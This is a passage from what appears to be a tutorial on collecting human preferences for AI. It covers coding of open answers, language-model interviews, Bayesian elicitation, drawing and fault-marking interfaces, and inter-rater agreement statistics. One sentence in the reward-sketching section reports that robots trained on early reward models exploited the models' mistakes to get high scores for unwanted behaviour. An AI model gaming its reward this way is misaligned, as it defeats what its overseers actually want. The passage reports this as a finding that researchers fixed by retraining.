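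The developer should keep the original answer next to the codes, along with the exact question and any follow-ups. The code "short" doesn't record that the respondent asked for 60 words, so the team will need the original text if it later decides to separate summaries under 50 words from longer ones.

### Checking the coding

A second person should code some of the answers without seeing the first person's codes. In the PRISM study, a second coder did this for 10% of the answers. Agreement was 0.49 on *kappa*, a measure that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The researchers call this moderate. Each coder seemed to interpret a few codes consistently, but differently from the other, notably those for kindness and customisation. Figures such as the 23% who wanted an AI to be kind and supportive therefore depend partly on who did the coding. The researchers suggest that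 coders develop the codebook together and discuss their disagreements. They should then test the new definitions on answers that neither has coded, since they will already have agreed on the answers they discussed.

Language models can do some of this work. The researchers first had a model build a codebook by itself, reading the answers one at a time and using software tools to maintain its list of codes. The early codes were coherent and useful, but as more answers came in, the codes became too broad or duplicated one another, and the model rarely fixed them.

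The model did better with a codebook the researchers had prepared. On the 10% sample, its agreement with a human coder was 0.55, slightly above the 0.49 between the two people. But the first coder had seen the model's results before she coded the full set, and she noticed that they had made her more alert to requests for obedience, so the score doesn't show that the model can replace the second person. The model also assigned codes more freely, which made its counts higher, although nine of its ten most common values matched hers. Its results are probably good enough to show which requests are common, but less reliable for exact percentages.

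In their prompt, the researchers told the model to give evidence from the answer before assigning a code. The prompt's own example breaks this rule by attributing to a respondent a remark about AI not being "too smart" that isn't in the sample answer. They may have added the remark just to show what a −1 looks like. Anyone who reuses the prompt should correct the example. It would also help to require exact quotations and have a simple program check that each one appears in the answer.

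### What people asked for in PRISM

The table shows how many of the 1,500 people wanted or rejected some of the features, according to the human coder.

| Feature | Wanted it | Mixed or unclear | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on accurate facts | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Is kind and supportive | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Solves practical problems | 334 | 0 | 0 |
| Is polite | 331 | 4 | 4 |
| Sounds or acts human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
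| Follows rules and guardrails on content | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Takes sides or influences users | 12 | 5 | 265 |

People disagreed most openly about whether an AI should seem human. Some wanted it to provide emotional support, and one wanted "a false compassion" despite knowing that it had no feelings. Others wanted it to keep its distance or found a humanlike AI creepy. A developer who averaged these answers might build a mildly human-sounding assistant that neither side wanted. People who disliked guardrails often called them censorship, and one person with mixed feelings about them complained that an AI had flagged their own fiction.

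Many requests came with conditions. One person wrote that the AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked", and others ruled out aggressive language unless a user requested it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that binary comparisons can't capture the difference between what an AI should do "by default" and what it should do "if requested". This seems slightly too strong, because a reward model usually receives the user's prompt as well as the reply, so it could learn the condition from comparisons that include prompts with and without the request. But the developer may only find out that she needs both kinds of prompt by reading descriptions.

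The researchers also checked a random sample of 50 conversations between PRISM participants and chatbots. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the reply with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to show how common this is, but they suggest that a description can be useful because people may want accurate answers without being able to recognise them.

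### Letting a language model ask the questions

Interviewing hundreds of people takes a lot of human time, so several groups have tried giving the job to a language model. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call their method *generative active task elicitation* (GATE). It works as follows:

1. The researchers tell the model what it needs to learn, such as which articles a person likes to read.
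2. The model reads the conversation so far and writes the question it judges most informative.
3. The person answers in as much detail as she likes, and the model writes another question. They continue for five minutes.
4. The model reads the transcript and estimates the probability that she would say yes to each of several new cases, such as articles that didn't come up in the conversation.
5. She judges the same cases herself. If the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scores 0.8 when she says yes and 0.2 when she says no.

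The researchers used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to generate three types of question: open questions, yes-or-no questions, and invented cases for the person to judge. For comparison, other participants spent up to five minutes writing a paragraph about their preferences. In the article task, two more groups labelled existing articles, which were chosen at random for one group and for variety for the other.

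| Task | Participants | Test cases | Open questions against the methods without GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which articles would you read? | 183 | 16 | Better |
| When is it ethical to steal a loaf of bread? | 121 | 28 | No significant difference |
| What looks like a valid email address? | 84 | 54 | Better |

People found answering the questions no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so. The results rest on a score that rewards a method for improving the model's predictions early in the five minutes. When Li and colleagues compared only the final predictions, GATE still generally did better, but the difference wasn't always statistically significant, so much of its advantage may come from improving the predictions sooner.

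The email result is also weaker than it looks, because the written paragraphs made the model's predictions slightly worse than having no information about the person. The open questions did better than the paragraphs, but not significantly better than no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu", probably because they had just listed the endings that came to mind.

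People also overestimated how complete their descriptions were. After writing about the articles they liked, they rated their coverage of the important points at 5.3 out of 7 on average. Once they had judged the test articles, the average fell to 3.9. For the bread task it fell from 5.4 to 4.8. A developer who collects written descriptions can show people a few real outputs afterwards and let them revise what they wrote. She should keep both versions, because seeing the outputs may have changed what people want.

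A language model's questions might also influence the people who answer them. Li and colleagues had some people answer the model's questions and others write a paragraph, then compared the two groups' answers to the test cases and saw no shift. But they compared the share of each group who said yes, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The study also included only English speakers in the United States.

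Sometimes the questions were poor. Mixtral, an open model that the researchers also tested, tended to get stuck on one topic. When one person mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, it asked about that for more than ten turns. When the person then asked to talk about running, Mixtral asked about articles on how running builds resilience, including "in a post-apocalyptic scenario". *AInterviewer* (2026) describes an open-source platform that makes the model follow an interview guide strictly, which should prevent this, although its pilot results are preliminary. Researchers using an unguided model should read the first twenty transcripts before collecting hundreds more.

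### Mixing descriptions with chosen comparisons

Some preferences are hard to express, even in answer to good questions. A reader may know that she likes both science and local news but not how much more she likes one than the other. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) presents OPEN (Optimal Preference Elicitation with Natural language), a method for learning how much weight a person gives each preference.

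A language model lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. A separate statistical model starts with many estimates of how much weight the person gives each feature. It then evaluates questions that compare two imaginary articles with two features each. Ten features make 45 such articles, which can be paired in 990 ways.

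The statistical model picks the pair that it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most:

Expected information gain = H(θ) − average of H(θ | answer)

Here θ stands for the person's weights, and H measures uncertainty about them. The average is over her possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is. If nearly all the guesses predict that she'd choose science over finance, asking her would add little information. If half firmly predict science and the other half firmly predict finance, her answer will rule out many of the guesses.

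The language model then turns the chosen pair into an ordinary question with an example article for each option. Once the person picks one, the statistical model gives more weight to the guesses that predicted her answer and chooses the next pair. It predicts her later choices with the Bradley–Terry model, calculating each article's score from her estimated weights.

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* reports a user study in which about 40 people used each version. They answered questions for five minutes, then chose between articles in 15 pairs. OPEN predicted their choices better than the methods that relied only on a language model. Predictions were much worse when the questions were worded as lists of features that people had to interpret themselves.

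When a language model made the predictions, however, open questions worked far better than comparisons, including OPEN's own. OPEN's advantage came partly from its statistical predictions, which couldn't use free text. The test may also have slightly favoured OPEN, since it used pairwise comparisons, as OPEN's questions did.

The researchers also asked people to rank the ten features by importance. These rankings predicted their choices poorly, even when the researchers tried different ways of turning ranks into weights. This is good evidence that people can name what matters to them without being able to say how much each one matters. For a small project, a developer could collect descriptions first, then write a few comparisons that make people trade off the features they mentioned. For example, the woman could choose between sixty words that cover only the vote and a hundred that also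 cover the bus fares.

### Interviewing tens of thousands of people

The largest recent study of this kind is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. For one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with an account for Claude, its chatbot, to be interviewed by the chatbot. Claude interviewed 80,508 people from 159 countries in 70 languages. Anthropic had earlier tested the interview tool on 1,250 professionals.

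Anthropic says that researchers set the goals and questions for its interviews, Claude drafts an interview guide, and the researchers finalise it. In this study, Claude asked everyone a fixed set of questions, including "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?", and adapted its follow-ups to their answers. Claude then classified the transcripts, putting each person's main want in one category but allowing for several concerns. People voiced 2.3 concerns on average.

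People most often wanted better professional work (19%), personal growth or wellbeing (14%), help with organising life (14%) and more free time (11%). Follow-up questions often changed their answers. Many began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, some said they really wanted more time with their families. A worker in Colombia said AI had let them cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks.

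A single written answer would not have shown this, but the follow-up may also have shaped what people said. Someone who has to explain why she wants faster email will naturally look for a deeper reason, and family is an easy one to give. The coding also puts each person in only one category, even someone who wants both efficient work and time at home. A team running its own interviews could ask half the people a differently worded follow-up, and code the first answer separately from the later ones. If the wording changes the results a lot, the team shouldn't assume the later answers describe wants people already had.

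The percentages also come from an unusual group, active Claude users who had found it worth using, and the interviewer asked about hopes before concerns, which Anthropic acknowledges may have encouraged positive answers.

It's still unclear how well language models interview compared with people. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) reports on two studies that used an AI voice interviewer, and says that it did not test whether the answers were as rich as those a human would get, or whether the transcripts were accurate. A developer can run a small test by randomly assigning twenty people to a human interviewer and twenty to a model, then having someone code the transcripts without knowing which interviewer each came from. If the human's transcripts contain many more specific details, such as "sixty words", the model probably isn't following up well enough.

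## Collecting drawings and other marks people make

When a want is hard to put into words, such as how much space to leave around a photograph, people can draw it. Researchers use the word "drawing" for three different tasks:

- **Drawing the target.** A person draws the thing she wants, such as a page layout or the path of a robot arm.
- **Drawing a curve.** She watches a recording and draws a line that rises as things go well and falls as they go badly.
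- **Marking faults.** She circles or paints over the parts of a finished output that are wrong.

Only a drawing of the target can show something that no model has produced yet. Curves and fault marks record a person's judgment of an existing output, so they are more like ratings.

### Drawing a layout

People need to know what to draw and how their marks will be interpreted. For the council summary, the instruction could be: "Draw the page as you would like to see it on your phone. Draw one box for each part and write in it what the part contains. Neatness doesn't matter." The drawing area should have the proportions of a phone screen, or the person may design a page that won't fit on one.

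The developer stores the picture and each box's label, position and size. Suppose the drawing area is 400 pixels wide and 800 high, and the woman's box for the vote is 360 wide, 240 high and 40 pixels from the top. The box covers 27% of the drawing area and starts 5% of the way down. The developer can compare these percentages across screens of different sizes.

The numbers are more exact than her wishes. She probably wouldn't mind if the box covered 25% of the page, but she might object strongly if it moved below the photograph. A useful follow-up is "Which of these parts have to stay where you put them?"

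### Drawing a robot's path

Robotics provides a detailed test of drawing as a way to show what one wants. People usually teach a robot arm by steering it through a task, and they have to move the objects before each new example so that the robot learns to cope with different positions. Mehta, Nemlekar and colleagues (2025), in *L2D2*, let people draw the movement on a photograph instead. Their system, short for "Learning from 2D Drawings", works as follows:

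1. A fixed camera photographs the arm and its table. The person types the names of the objects that matter, such as "bowl", and software moves them to random places in the photograph.
2. On a tablet, she draws a line from the robot's gripper along the path it should take. She then selects points on the line where the gripper should rotate, open or close.
3. The system stores a list of points. Each has two coordinates, three rotation angles and a 0 or 1 for the gripper.
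4. A neural network converts each flat point into a position in the room. It learns to do this from examples that software generates before anyone draws.
5. The difference between each position and the next gives the movement to make, and the robot learns to imitate these movements.
6. The robot tries the task, and the person gives a few physical demonstrations to correct it. The system uses them to improve the conversion in step 4, then retrains the robot on the drawings and the demonstrations.

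Step 4 is difficult because a line on a photograph shows movement left, right, up and down, but not towards or away from the camera. Mehta and colleagues measure the loss like this:

Information loss = variance in depth / total variance in all three directions

If the arm's positions have a variance of 5 from side to side, 4 up and down and 1 in depth, a flat drawing loses 10% of the total variance. The researchers therefore point the camera along the direction in which the arm's position varies least. A camera that measures depth wouldn't solve the problem, because the person would still draw a flat line.

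#### The study with beginners

Twelve people who had never used the drawing interfaces taught the robot to drop a block in a bin and to scoop from a bowl. They practised with each interface for five minutes, then gave five examples per task. All five were physical demonstrations with the joystick, while L2D2 used four drawings and one physical demonstration. The researchers pooled everyone's examples before training, so the results don't show how well a robot would learn from one beginner.

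Each trained robot attempted each task from ten starting positions and got partial credit for completing part of it. L2D2's success rate didn't differ significantly from the joystick's for scooping (p = 0.69) or for the block (p = 0.14), but ten attempts may be too few to detect a real difference.

Teaching with L2D2 took less than 75% as long as teaching by joystick, and the researchers estimated that it saved beginners 20 minutes per 100 examples. Participants also found it less effort, and eight of the twelve preferred drawing to the joystick.

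Much of this advantage may come from not having to rearrange objects, rather than from drawing. People using the joystick had to move the objects by hand before every example, while software did this for people using L2D2. Mehta and colleagues think this explains the lower effort ratings. To measure the effect of drawing alone, someone else would have to reset the table for the joystick users.

When experts taught the robot to push a bowl and lift a cube, combining 50 drawings with 10 physical demonstrations worked significantly better than using drawings alone. The combination worked about as well as 60 joystick demonstrations.

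For a longer task, setting out a bowl and a can, the paper reports no significant difference between L2D2 and the joystick (p = 0.441), but the test statistic printed beside that figure, 11.37, would mean a very large difference. One of the two numbers is presumably a misprint.

#### Other sketches of intent

Mehta and colleagues tested two other recent methods that use a sketch to specify what the robot should do. In RT-Trajectory, a person draws a path on a photograph and enters the height of the gripper at key points, and a trained model uses the sketch as its instruction. In Sketch-to-Skill, the person draws the same path on two photographs taken from different angles, and software combines the two drawings.

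L2D2 did better than RT-Trajectory and Sketch-to-Skill in the beginners' tasks, but neither of those let people set the gripper's rotation, which put both methods at a disadvantage in scooping. The complaints are probably more useful than the ranking. Participants didn't know what heights to enter for RT-Trajectory, and their two drawings for Sketch-to-Skill often didn't match. People can draw a path they can see, but they struggle to supply the third dimension.

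### Drawing a curve over time

*Reward sketching* is an older method for judging recordings. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) asked annotators to watch videos of a robot doing a task such as stacking a green block on a red one. They moved a cursor through the video and drew a curve showing how close the robot was to finishing. If the robot had achieved the goal, the curve had to reach a green band at the top.

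The software stored a value from 0 to 1 for each time step. A full recording lasted 20 seconds and had 200 time steps, so one curve could supply 200 values. Annotators could label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

Annotators agreed closely about which moments in a recording were better, but often drew their curves at different heights. Ratings have the same problem, because people don't share a scale. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained the reward model mainly on the order of moments within a recording. If an annotator drew one moment more than 0.2 above another, the model's score for it had to be at least 0.1 higher, and the penalty was equal to any shortfall. Suppose an annotator drew two moments at 0.6 and 0.3, and the model scored them 0.50 and 0.45. The model's scores differ by 0.05, which is 0.05 less than required, so the penalty is 0.05. If the annotator had drawn the moments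 at 0.6 and 0.5, there would be no penalty whatever the model's scores.

A separate rule for success required the model to give a score of 0.9 or more to moments that annotators had drawn above 0.85, and 0.7 or less to moments drawn below 0.85. Robots trained on early versions of the reward model often exploited its mistakes, getting high scores for unwanted behaviour. Annotators then drew curves for recordings of this behaviour and the researchers retrained the model, usually two or three times per task.

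The method works only when people can say which of two moments is better. Cabi and colleagues expected it to fail for walking, which repeats the same positions, and for tasks where speed matters. If the woman drew a curve while listening to a spoken council summary, it might show that she lost interest during the part about bus fares, but it wouldn't show whether she wanted that part shorter, later or left out.

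#### From curves to marked events

Later projects moved away from free curves. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) used a similar interface but asked raters to draw a single spike at the moment of success, because the researchers found that continuous curves took too long to draw and were inconsistent between raters. The spike records whether and when the task succeeded, but not partial progress.

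*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) kept the curves and added a way to find mistakes in them. The researchers trained a small reward model on all the curves, looked at those it fitted worst, corrected any mistakes and retrained the model. This catches mistakes efficiently, but a curve can also fit badly because the person who drew it wants something unusual, so anyone studying preferences should ask that person before correcting it.

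In more recent methods, people mark events, and the curve is calculated from those marks. In *ACAP* (2026), annotators mark when a robot reaches each milestone on a written list. For example, if the task is to put four flowers in a vase, each flower adds 25%, though annotators can also give scores in between.

Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, divide a long task into steps. Annotators mark where each step ends, and any stretch where the robot performs badly or loses ground. Software then calculates progress:

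Progress = (completed steps + progress within the current step) / total steps

If a robot has finished six of nine steps in building a model aeroplane and is halfway through the seventh, its progress is 6.5/9, or 72%. If it then drops a screw, it loses its progress on that step, and the total falls to 6/9, or 67%.

The researchers had 12 annotators label 100 recordings and compared this method with assigning progress scores directly. Two reviewers then checked whether each annotation followed the instructions.

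| What annotators provided | Accepted without revision | Minutes per minute of video |
|---|---|---|
| Progress scores | 76% | 2.6 |
| Good and bad stretches only | 90% | 1.4 |
| Ends of steps only | 96% | 1.1 |
| Ends of steps, and good and bad stretches | 90% | 1.5 |

Marking events was faster and produced fewer procedural errors. Marking only the ends of steps did best on both measures, but it misses the dropped screw. The comparison didn't include a drawn curve. Acceptance shows only that annotators followed the rules, not that the final curve matched their opinion.

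A calculated curve also contains a decision that no annotator made. Cao and colleagues give every step an equal share of the progress, although someone might care far more about the wing than about one screw. Equal shares are fine for tracking a task with an agreed goal, but a developer who wants to know what people value should ask them how much each step is worth.

### Marking what is wrong

Marking an image shows which part of it is bad, which a low rating doesn't show. *Agentic Retoucher for Text-To-Image Generation* (2026) presents GenBlemish-27K, a dataset of 6,025 generated images with 27,507 marked faults, or about 4.6 per image. For each fault, several annotators independently marked the centre, chose a category and wrote a short description. The dataset stores these annotations with the image and the prompt that produced it.

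Every mark is a circle with a radius one-twentieth of the image's height, so it shows where a fault is but not how far it extends. A language model expanded the descriptions, so their wording isn't reliable evidence of how people talk about faults. The researchers report over 95% agreement between the annotators' majority vote and an expert check, but this doesn't show how often individual annotators agreed with one another.

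Boxes record more about size. One record in *SalArt-VQA* (2026), a test of whether AI models can find faults in images, has the type "count anomaly" and a box from pixel 322 to 414 across and 181 to 271 down. Annotators also write down where the fault is and the evidence for it, which makes it easier to tell whether the problem is an extra finger or the shape of the whole hand.

Instructions should tell annotators to mark things that look wrong separately from things the user didn't ask for, as three annotators do on each edited image in *EditRefiner* (2026). They draw a box around the whole faulty object and put small disks on the exact flaws. Software turns each disk into a blob that fades away from the centre, then combines the blobs into a map with a value for every pixel.

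Something missing is harder to mark. If a user asked for a dog and the image has none, the annotator has to guess where it should have been, or could instead mark the word "dog" in the prompt. *ImageDoctor* (2025), a model that predicts where people will see faults, identifies such words as well as regions of the image.

Unmarked areas are ambiguous too, because the annotator may have liked them, overlooked them or run out of marks. *GeneVA* (2025), a dataset of faults in generated videos, let people mark only five faults per video so that they would report the most noticeable ones. The limit is a sensible way to prevent nitpicking, but a video with five marks may have many more faults.

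Marks may also be more consistent than ratings. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compared rating an image's realism from 1 to 5 with painting over its faults, and converted each painted area into a share of the image's pixels. Its measure of disagreement was 62.2% with ratings and 0% with painting. However, two people who paint over different hands of the same size get the same number, so the 0% figure doesn't show that people saw the same faults. Checking that requires measuring how much the painted areas overlap.

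### Separating what people want from what they can draw

A drawing reflects both what a person wants and what she can draw. If the woman's photograph ends up squeezed against the edge of the page, she may want it there, or she may have run out of room.

Most adults draw poorly. In *The relationship between shape perception accuracy and drawing ability*, Robles, Bies and colleagues (2022) had 125 people make one-minute pencil sketches of 25 photographs. Two raters scored the sketches for accuracy from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.16. The 16 people who had taken a college art course averaged 2.22, not significantly higher than the others' 2.15, so a developer is unlikely to learn whose drawings to trust by asking about art courses. People who judged shapes more accurately did draw better, but the link was weak (errors of judgment correlated with drawing accuracy at r = −0.26, accounting for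 about 7% of its variation).

Positions seem much easier to draw than appearances. *A tutorial on capturing mental representations through drawing and crowd-sourced scoring* (Bainbridge, 2021) describes an experiment in which people drew 12 scenes from memory. They drew about 150 objects each on average and put them very close to the right places. The participants weren't artists, and many said they lacked confidence in their drawing. A layout made of boxes should therefore be readable even if the person who drew it can't draw a face.

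Several remedies can reduce the effect of skill:

- **Copying.** The person first copies a simple layout. If her copied boxes drift to the left, a similar drift in her own design probably means nothing. Bainbridge uses copies of photographs in this way, as a limit on how much detail to expect in drawings from memory.
- **Tracing.** She draws over an existing page or photograph, keeping what she likes. This helps with proportions, but it may also keep her close to the original design.
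- **Templates.** She arranges ready-made boxes and shapes. Templates require almost no skill, but they bring back the problem of supplied options. If there's no box labelled "map", fewer people will ask for a map.
- **Explaining aloud.** She describes each part as she draws it, or writes labels. A recording also shows which marks were accidents.
- **Confirming.** The developer turns the drawing into a finished page and asks, "Is this what you meant?"

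Asking the person to confirm the interpretation is the most direct check because she can correct any mistakes herself. The developer should ask why she makes each change, since she may be correcting the record of what she wanted ("You misread my drawing") or expressing a new preference ("now that I see it, I'd like it smaller"). As with revised descriptions, the developer should keep both versions.

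These remedies come partly from memory research, so they need a short trial before anyone relies on them to elicit preferences. Drawing is also tiring. Bainbridge's participants took about two minutes per drawing, and the most she had asked of anyone was about 30 drawings.

### Scoring drawings

A developer with hundreds of drawings can pay strangers to score them. In Bainbridge's method, each scorer sees a photograph with one object highlighted and says whether that object appears in the drawing. Five scorers judge each object, and the majority answer is used. Other scorers then fit an ellipse around the drawn object, and the median of five ellipses gives its position and size.

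Bainbridge argues that crowd scoring removes the subjectivity of having the experimenter interpret the drawings. This works well in memory studies because scorers can consult the photograph that the person saw, but a drawing of a page that someone wants has no original to compare it with. Designers often use a box with a cross through it to mean "picture goes here", but five strangers might all agree, wrongly, that it means "delete this". Crowds are better suited to finding and measuring the parts of a drawing, while the person who drew it should say what those parts mean.

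Computer vision can measure the amount of ink, the colours and the symmetry in a drawing, and estimate which objects it contains. But comparing a drawing with a photograph pixel by pixel is often misleading. People leave most of the paper white because colouring it in is tedious, not because they want a white background. Bainbridge recommends comparing the objects instead, and the same applies to two people's layouts. For example, two pages with the vote at the top and a photograph below are similar even if few of their lines coincide.

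Storing the pen movements as well as the final picture lets a developer see what someone drew first and what she erased. It may also help to detect fakes. Bainbridge wrote in 2021 that bots couldn't yet do drawing tasks, but it would be unwise to count on that now.

### Wants that are hard to draw

Drawing works much less well for opinions. Li, Deva and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Picture Paint a Thousand Words?*, asked 41 adults in the United States to draw and type their views on two topics. One group was given vaccination and education spending, and the other generative AI and the effect of cycling on traffic accidents. After practising by drawing their favourite fruit, participants read the instruction "Please draw a picture to represent your views". The researchers kept it vague to avoid influencing what people drew.

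The researchers sorted the 82 drawings using a codebook. Sixty included an object related to the topic (such as a syringe), 31 had a face, and 28 showed a scene. People mostly used faces and symbols to show whether they approved of something, and scenes or diagrams to show how one thing affects another. Four drawings were unintelligible, and eleven showed the topic but no opinion about it. One person drew only a syringe, then typed that vaccines prevent deadly illnesses.

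Drawings often left out doubts and conditions. One participant wrote that AI could have both good and bad effects but drew only a smiling robot. The researchers count 17 typed answers hedged in this way and say seven of the matching drawings showed the hedging only in part. A table in the paper gives 37 instead of 17, so the count is uncertain. Nine typed answers contained a condition, and seven of the matching drawings left it out. For 69 of the 82 pairs, participants said the text was closer to their view than the drawing.

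The researchers propose new formats that use faces for approval and branching sliders for exceptions, but they haven't yet validated them. Their study suggests that a drawing needs a text box beside it, with a question such as "When would you want something different?" The study concerned opinions rather than designs, so it doesn't imply that people should describe a page layout in words.

The table applies this to some wants from earlier examples and a few new ones.

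| What the person wants | Can she draw it? | What else to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The vote at the top, in a large box | Yes | Labels, and which parts must not move |
| A robot arm that goes around a cup | Yes, if the camera angle shows the path | Whether the whole path matters or only where it ends |
| A pause before the bus fares in a spoken summary | Yes, on a timeline | How long the pause should be |
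| An honest summary | No | A description of what would make her trust it |
| The model's opinion, but only if she asks | Only with separate drawings | A sentence stating the condition |

Honesty is hard to draw because an honest summary and a dishonest one can look the same. Drawings can sometimes show conditions. For example, the woman can draw one page for days with a budget vote and another for days without one. If there are more than two or three conditions, writing them down is quicker.

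## Measuring agreement between raters

When several people judge the same summary, drawing or robot movement, a developer can calculate how closely the raters agree. This helps the developer decide how many raters to hire and which questions to rewrite. But the calculated agreement also depends on how many answers the form allows and how common each answer is, so figures from different projects are often not comparable.

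### Choices and codes

*Percent agreement* is the percentage of items on which two raters gave the same answer. With more than two raters, it is the average over every pair of raters. It overstates how well raters agree, because two people who picked at random between two options would still agree half the time.

*Cohen's kappa*, a measure for two raters, corrects for this:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

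Po is the proportion of items on which the raters agreed. Pe is the proportion on which they would agree by chance if each rater used every answer as often as she actually did. Multiplying the two raters' shares for each answer and adding the results gives Pe. If both raters pick each of two options half the time, Pe is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Agreement of 75% then gives a kappa of (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.50, which is halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

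Allowing ties changes Pe, the agreement expected by chance. If each rater answers "A" 40% of the time, "tie" 20% and "B" 40%, Pe is 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.16, or 0.36, so 60% agreement gives a kappa of 0.24/0.64, or 0.375. On an even two-way choice, the raters would need to agree about 69% of the time to get the same kappa.

*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to three or more raters. For each item, it uses the share of rater pairs who agree:

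Pi = sum of n(n − 1) over all answers / R(R − 1)

Here R is the number of raters and n is how many of them gave a particular answer. If four of five raters pick A, Pi is 12/20, or 0.6. Po is the average of Pi over all items, and Pe is the sum of the squares of each answer's overall share. The rest of the formula is the same as Cohen's. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, notes that Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of ratings for every item.

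In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average. Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, which is what the formula gives for that agreement rate when choices are split evenly between two options.

In pairwise comparisons, the developer should randomly label one output in each pair "1" and the other "2", then record every rater's choice under those labels, regardless of where the outputs appeared on the screen. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) calculated one measure of agreement from labels that followed the order in which each rater received the two replies. Because that order varied, two raters who preferred the same reply could count as disagreeing. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.01 for spoken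 replies and 0.03 for written ones, which the researchers attribute to the varying order.

Kappa can also be low when one answer is rare. Suppose two raters check 100 summaries for factual errors. Each flags ten, and they have five in common. They agree on 90 summaries, but Pe is 0.82, so kappa is only 0.44. *Gwet's AC1*, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.88. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap when people judged search results and "yes" answers were rare, with a kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846. The counts are worth reporting as well. In the first example, the raters flagged fifteen summaries between them but agreed on only five of those, which matters to anyone who wants to find errors.

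After two people have coded open-ended descriptions, each code needs its own kappa, as with the PRISM answers. A pooled kappa can hide codes with low agreement. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63 for completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 for relevancy, structural clarity and scope adherence. The pooled kappa was 0.54, although the average of the four can't be higher than 0.36. If most outputs score well on one criterion and badly on another, raters' agreement about that difference raises the pooled kappa, even if they can't agree which outputs are better on either criterion.

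### Scores

Kappa treats every disagreement alike, so 4 against 5 counts as much as 1 against 5. *Krippendorff's alpha* lets the developer decide how serious each disagreement is by choosing a *distance function*:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average distance between two raters' scores for the same item, and De is the average distance between any two scores in the whole dataset. Suppose two raters score four summaries from 1 to 5:

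| | Summary 1 | Summary 2 | Summary 3 | Summary 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Second rater | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

If the distance is 0 for identical scores and 1 for different ones, Do is 0.5, De is 0.79 and alpha is 0.36. If the distance is the squared difference between the scores, Do is still 0.5, but De rises to 5.57 and alpha to 0.91. The second alpha makes more sense here, because the raters never differ by more than a point. Anyone who reports alpha should say which distance they used.

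Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing answers. When raters can choose a tie, the developer can count A versus B as a larger disagreement than A versus a tie. James calls alpha equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two raters and unordered categories, but the two estimate chance agreement slightly differently. In this example, kappa is 0.33 and alpha is 0.36.

For ratings on a long scale, the usual choice is the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of variation in the scores that comes from the items:

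ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + remaining variance)

Rater variance is high when some people score everything more harshly than others. One version of the ICC leaves out this variance and measures only *consistency*, while the version above measures *absolute agreement*. If one rater always scores one point below another, their consistency is perfect but their absolute agreement isn't. The difference matters most when different people rate different items, because a summary can then get a low score just because a harsh rater scored it.

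### One rater or the average of nine

An ICC can describe one person's scores or the average of several people's, and the ICC for the average is higher. Broukhim and colleagues report both. They took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two chatbot replies, and randomly assigned people to read the replies or hear them in a computer-generated voice. Participants rated each reply on a slider from 1 to 100 that didn't show the number. After exclusions, 94 people remained.

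| Replies | ICC for one rater | ICC for the average | Average number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken | 0.312 | 0.806 | 9.2 |
| Written | 0.241 | 0.738 | 8.9 |

The difference between spoken and written replies was not statistically significant on either measure.

The *Spearman–Brown formula* converts one kind of figure into the other. If r is the reliability for one rater and k is the number of raters, then:

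reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Someone who knows only the reliability of the average, R, can work backwards:

r = R / (k − (k − 1) × R)

If nine raters reach 0.80 together, r is 0.80 / (9 − 8 × 0.80) = 0.80 / 2.6, or about 0.31, which is very close to what Broukhim and colleagues measured for spoken replies. At this level, three raters would reach 0.57, five would reach 0.69 and twenty would reach 0.90. For the written replies, where agreement was lower, reaching 0.80 would take thirteen raters.

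The formula assumes that extra raters resemble the existing ones. It also doesn't distinguish error from taste. The average of nine people's scores is steadier than one person's score because their differences partly cancel out, including differences in taste, such as when one person wants sixty words and another wants two hundred.

Average ratings can be reliable even when a pair of replies has no clear winner. The ICC covers all 200 replies, so it rises when raters agree that the replies to one prompt are better than the replies to another. A comparison depends only on the gap between two replies to the same prompt, which may be small. Broukhim and colleagues also had an AI model rate the replies. When its ratings of the two replies were far apart, one person's ratings picked the same winner as the whole panel on 76–78% of prompts, compared with only 49–52% when they were close.

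The researchers suggest that a developer could save money by hiring two raters for a prompt if the AI's ratings differ by more than 9 points for speech or 23 for text, and three otherwise. This is reasonable for finding the panel's favourite, but two raters are too few to show whether a minority wants something else.

### Rankings

If everyone ranks the same items, *Kendall's W* measures their agreement from 0 to 1:

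W = 12 × S / (m² × (n³ − n))

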